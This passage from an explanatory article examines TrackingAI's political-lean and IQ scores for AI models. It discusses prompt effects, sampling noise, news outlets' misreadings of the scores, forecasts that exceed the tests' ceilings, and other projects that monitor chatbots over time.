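Models also lean left on other quizzes. Besides the Political Compass test, Rozado used the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test, and averaged ten attempts at each. In a later update based on four tests, Rozado found that newer models were still left of centre, although Grok-3 was closer to the centre. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with three questionnaires and placed about 96 percent of them on the libertarian left.

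These quizzes all ask models to respond to set statements, so they could share a weakness. Rozado treats them as only one way of studying a model's politics. But because their results agree, the lean probably doesn't come from quirks in the Political Compass questions.

A defender of TrackingAI could also argue that it doesn't need perfectly accurate positions to detect change. If the prompt always pushes scores two points to the left, every position on the chart is wrong, but the difference between two dates is still right. This can be written as a simple equation, where *P* is the position the model would have without the prompt's influence and *E* is the effect of the prompt:

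change in score = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁)

The second bracket is zero only if the new model reacts to the prompt the same way as the old one. Suppose both models would score −1 without the prompt, but the prompt moves the old one by −2 and the new one by −0.5. The chart would show a move from −3 to −1.5, and readers would think the model had become more moderate when only its reaction to the prompt had changed.

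Sakhawat and colleagues' results give the argument some support. When they varied the prompts, differences between models accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in scores. That makes it reasonable to compare models whose scores are far apart. Comparing two versions of the same model is less reliable, because their scores may be so close that even a small prompt effect matters.

Other experiments show that models can react very differently to the same prompt. When Röttger and colleagues told models they had to pick an option, the GPT-3.5 models gave a valid answer at least 80 percent of the time, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues asked seven open models to answer as various invented people. Adding a left-libertarian label to these people's descriptions moved all the largest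 models in the intended direction, but three of the four smallest moved to the right on the economic axis.

The newest models also often reason before they answer. Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models scored an average of 0.33 points further left economically in their reasoning mode, although the recommended settings for that mode also differed in other ways. Lott's prompt asks for an explanation but doesn't specify whether it should come before or after the choice. Replacing a model that answers immediately with one that reasons first changes the test, even with the same prompt.

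The problem can even affect a single model when it is updated. In Kamal and colleagues' experiment, extra training significantly changed how Gemma and Mistral reacted to different wordings, but there was no clear sign of this for Llama 3 or Falcon. So the assumption behind the fixed prompt seems to hold for some models but not others, and a chart based on one prompt can't show which.

Large, lasting changes on TrackingAI are still worth taking seriously, especially when the written explanations change along with the choices. A shift of less than a point between two generations of a model is much weaker evidence. Lott could make these shifts easier to interpret by also testing a second wording of the prompt. If a model moved by the same amount under both, its reaction to one particular wording would be unlikely to explain the shift.

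## How journalists and researchers use the data

News stories based on TrackingAI usually announce a record IQ, rank many models, or report which way chatbots lean politically. CryptoSlate's story about o3 from 17 April 2025, a typical record story, said the model had scored higher than 98 percent of people, the cut-off for joining Mensa. o3's score of 136 would actually be higher than about 99 percent. The article also mixed up the methods of the IQ and political tests.

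A year later, CryptoSlate presented GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 as a possible signal for investors, alongside inflation figures and central bank minutes. It compared the score with o3's 136 and said the jump suggested "acceleration rather than drift". But GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 147 in December 2025, so the latest gain was 3 points, or about one more right answer per sitting. The best score had risen about 16 points in the seven months before o3's record and only 14 in the year after it. Progress may still have sped up, since the test's maximum score is 151, which left little room for a larger rise.

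Ranked charts have similar problems. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) compared a top score of 145 with 135 in "the 2025 results", a figure from Voronoi's June 2025 chart. Pulse wrote that 135 was the top score in 2025 and that the rise to 145 illustrated "exponential growth". Two scores can't show that growth is exponential, and the December figure of 147 was higher than both.

Electronics360's *How smart are AI models?* (2025) wrongly said that the models at the top of the chart "cannot read or process images". o3, which led the chart, can read images. The label "text-only" meant that o3 had received the puzzles as text.

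The National Pulse's *AI Political Bias Tracker* is an early example of using the data on political lean. Judging by the models it lists, it dates from the winter of 2023–24, after Grok's launch and before Google renamed Bard. Its headline called the major models "Economically and Socially Leftist", although the test's social axis does not run from left to right.

The article did make good use of the archive by quoting individual answers. Grok strongly agreed that making peace with the establishment is an important aspect of maturity, while its Fun Mode disagreed. ChatGPT strongly disagreed, but GPT-4 took the pro-establishment side. Such quotations let readers judge a model's reasoning, but they are weak evidence of a lasting difference between models because a model's answer to a single statement can easily change.

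### Why the same model gets different scores

In the spring and summer of 2025, four publications published TrackingAI's Mensa Norway scores for some of the same models. One of them, the blog Mr Branding (2025), printed a long table of scores.

| Published | Source | o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2025 | CryptoSlate | 136 | not yet released |
| 5 June 2025 | Voronoi | 135 | 127 |
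| 13 June 2025 | Mr Branding | 133 | 118 |
| 1 July 2025 | Electronics360 | 133 | 127 |

The moving average can easily explain the o3 figures. A score of 136 means 30 right answers per sitting, and 133 means 29. Suppose o3 has a 6-in-7 chance of solving each puzzle, independently. The standard deviation is then about 6 points for a single run and about 3.3 points for the difference between two separate seven-run averages, so a 3-point drop could easily be chance. The choice of entry can't be the reason, because o3's vision entry scored only 86 in Mr Branding's table.

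Claude 4 Sonnet's figures seem to show a sharp fall followed by a full recovery. The fall may be real or just noise, since the model was only two weeks old on 5 June and its first average could have come from very few runs. The recovery is more doubtful. Electronics360's figures for Claude 4 Sonnet and the third-placed Gemini model are identical to those Voronoi published almost four weeks earlier, and it describes the IQ scale in nearly the same words, so it probably reused older data for those two models. If so, plotting the scores by publication date would show a recovery that never happened.

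None of these stories mentioned a much larger change further down the list. The text entry for o1 Pro scored 122 in April, but by 13 June Mr Branding listed it at 102, a drop of six or seven right answers per sitting. That is far too large to be ordinary luck. The model could have got worse, the site could have changed how it ran the test, or the blog could have copied the number wrongly. Re-testing models should help people notice drops like this, but journalists writing about the top models have no reason to look for them.

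GPT-5.4 Pro's two reported scores in 2026, 150 and 145, probably come from different entries. The 145 belongs to the vision entry, but CryptoSlate didn't say which entry scored 150. If it was the text entry, the 5-point gap would be unsurprising, because GPT-5.2 Pro's entries were 12 points apart in December. But a text entry at 150 should have topped Voronoi's ranking, unless the ranking left it out.

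Averaging alone is a less likely explanation, because the model would have had to become much less reliable within weeks. Over seven sittings, an average of 145 means 14 wrong answers, while an average of 150 means two or three.

Journalists and researchers could prevent most of this confusion by naming the test, entry and date, and stating whether the score is an average or a single run. A careful citation would read, "On 13 June 2025, o3's text entry had a recent average of 133 on the Mensa Norway test." Ideally, they would also give the number of runs, which matters most for a new model.

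### Two forecasts

The clearest research use of the scores is a forecast that Jaš made with Matjaž Gams of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. They fitted a straight line to each test's top monthly scores from May 2024 to September 2025 and extended the lines by a year. In their tables, the lines reach 170 on Mensa Norway and 145 on the Offline Test by September 2026.

TrackingAI can't report either score because the highest possible scores on its two tests are 151 and 136. Under the site's formula, a score of 170 would require 41 correct answers on a 35-question test. Even if models had improved as fast as the paper predicted, these tests couldn't have confirmed it.

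Readers can still judge the forecast up to the point where the lines meet the ceilings. The Mensa line reaches 151 around March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in early April, so that part of the forecast was very accurate. The Offline line passes 130 at about the same time, but the best score stayed below 130 until July, when GPT-5.6 jumped to the ceiling. The forecast was about four months early on this test, which contamination is less likely to affect.

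The line's accuracy on Mensa Norway was partly luck, because it fits earlier scores badly. It shows the best AI reaching 100 in December 2024, but Claude 3 had passed 100 that March and o1 had scored about 120 in September. Jaš and Gams covered only models released from May 2024 onwards, which explains why Claude 3 is missing but not why the line is so far below o1. Starting from about 80 also made the line steeper. It rises by about 3.3 points a month, compared with about 2.2 from Claude 3's 100 to the 140 reached in September 2025.

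The published version of the paper adds a second forecast using a jump-diffusion model, a type economists use to price options, which combines a steady trend with small random movements and occasional sudden jumps. Across 100 simulated paths, the average score by late 2026 was about 170 on Mensa Norway and 154 on the Offline Test. Jaš and Gams treat this as support for the straight-line forecasts, but it is not independent evidence because both methods extend the same 17 months of scores. Both also predict scores above the ceilings. Jaš and Gams chose the strength of the simulated movements themselves, setting it to half to get a more conservative result.

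Unlike an earlier version by Jaš and Gams, the published version also warns that talk of AI surpassing human IQ may be misleading. But it still predicts that models will surpass more than 99.87 percent of living people by late 2026. The reference list also needs checking because it gives the same DOI (the code that identifies an article) for two different titles.

Lott's own forecast was less ambitious. After o1's result in September 2024, The Deep Dive quoted him as saying, "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026." Whether he was right depends on which test he meant, and the quote doesn't specify one. On Mensa Norway, the forecast came true slightly early. Analytics Vidhya reported a score of 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. No model can pass 140 on the Offline Test, where a perfect score is 136.

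Forecasts of the number of right answers would be easier to judge. Nobody would predict 41 out of 35.

### Systems built to detect change

Other projects also ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly, but with designs better suited to spotting sudden changes. AI Watchman sends AI models the same queries on hundreds of social topics every week. Danaé Metaxa, a University of Pennsylvania computer scientist who works on the project, and Alex Engler described some early results in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In August 2025, GPT-4.1 seemed to start refusing more requests about Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler say these results can't prove what caused the changes.

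TrackingAI would probably have missed both. None of its 62 political statements is about Israel. One is about abortion, but if a model refused to respond to it for a week, the site would score an earlier answer. A reader could still find the refusal in the count of refused questions that Lott includes in the compass details.

AI Watchman's team also found that a prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. If a model refuses a question half the time, asking once doesn't show how often it refuses. Asking 20 times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is rough but good enough to detect a large change. To repeat all 62 statements 20 times, TrackingAI would have to ask each model 1,240 questions per test run, which would be expensive for such a small project.

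During the 2024 US presidential campaign, an MIT-led team worked on a much larger scale. It put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025), equivalent to about 111 full rounds. Zhao (2025) reported in *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* that the answers shifted with model updates and election events.

Asking models questions almost daily makes it possible to compare a change in their answers with that day's news. If a dozen models from different companies all changed at once, an outside event would be the more likely cause, while a change in only one model would suggest that its maker caused it. TrackingAI's monthly political averages are too coarse for this comparison, although a reader could try it with the dated answers in the archive. The election team gathered answers only up to the November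 2024 vote, but TrackingAI has continued to collect them.

In 2025, The New York Times instead tested successive versions of Grok. Comparing known versions ties a change to a particular release without daily testing. But the tester has to know when the version has changed, and companies don't always announce that.

Brookings ran the Political Compass test itself instead of using TrackingAI's scores, so its results are a separate measurement that is useful for checking the site's.

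| Project | What it asks | How often | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackingAI | 62 political statements and two IQ tests | no fixed interval promised | comparing many models over years |
| AI Watchman | prompts on hundreds of social topics | weekly | changes in what models refuse |
| MIT-led study | 12,000 election questions | almost daily during the 2024 campaign | dating a change to within days |

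### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that single studies, however good, are not enough. Chatbots can change without notice, and most of their answers disappear. A researcher who decides in 2027 to study what chatbots told voters in 2026 will not be able to go back and ask them. Metaxa and Engler compare ongoing monitoring to the long-running surveys that social scientists use to follow families and the labour market.

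They think this matters because so many people now get political information from AI. In a March 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans said they used it for news at least occasionally. They also doubt that companies will supply the data themselves, because social media platforms have often restricted researchers' access. They want legal protection for outside testers and shared systems to spread the cost.

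Rozado had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, when he wrote in the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* of "an urgent need for independent platforms" to monitor political bias. TrackingAI had been monitoring it for more than a year by then.

Metaxa helps run one of these systems and so has an interest in the argument, but its main point, that nobody can recover an answer that wasn't recorded, is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much any monitor can reveal about what ordinary users see, because chatbots increasingly remember details about the people they talk to, and companies add filters and hidden instructions to their products. If the questions are public, a company could also train its models to answer them well without changing much else.

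### What the archive adds and what it lacks

TrackingAI's archive goes back to 2023 and holds answers from models that are no longer available, such as Bard and Claude 2. A researcher who wanted to know how Bard justified its answers on tax could look up what it wrote and when. The election study has far more answers, but they come from one campaign and concern one subject. AI Watchman's published findings start in 2025.

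Serious research with the archive would require knowing exactly which version of a model gave each answer. "Bing" and "Mistral", which appear in Mr Branding's table, are the names of a product and a company that have each used several models. Even a precise name can be ambiguous. The table lists o4-mini at 126 and o4-mini-high, the same model with more time to reason, at 90. The lower score might belong to a vision entry that lost its label, but readers can't tell from the table.

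Researchers would also need to download the data, and Lott doesn't describe a way to export it. Following ten models through one political test a month for two years would require 14,880 answers, which would be impractical to copy by hand. A file with one row per answer would also let others check a paper like Jaš and Gams's without guessing which entries and runs went into each monthly score.

Finally, they would need the score of every run to interpret a change like o1 Pro's fall from 122 to 102. If all seven runs scored about 102, something lasting had probably changed. But a run with no right answers scores 46 on the site's formula, and averaging two such runs with five at 122 gives about 100. A technical fault that spoiled two runs could therefore explain the whole drop, even if the model hadn't changed.
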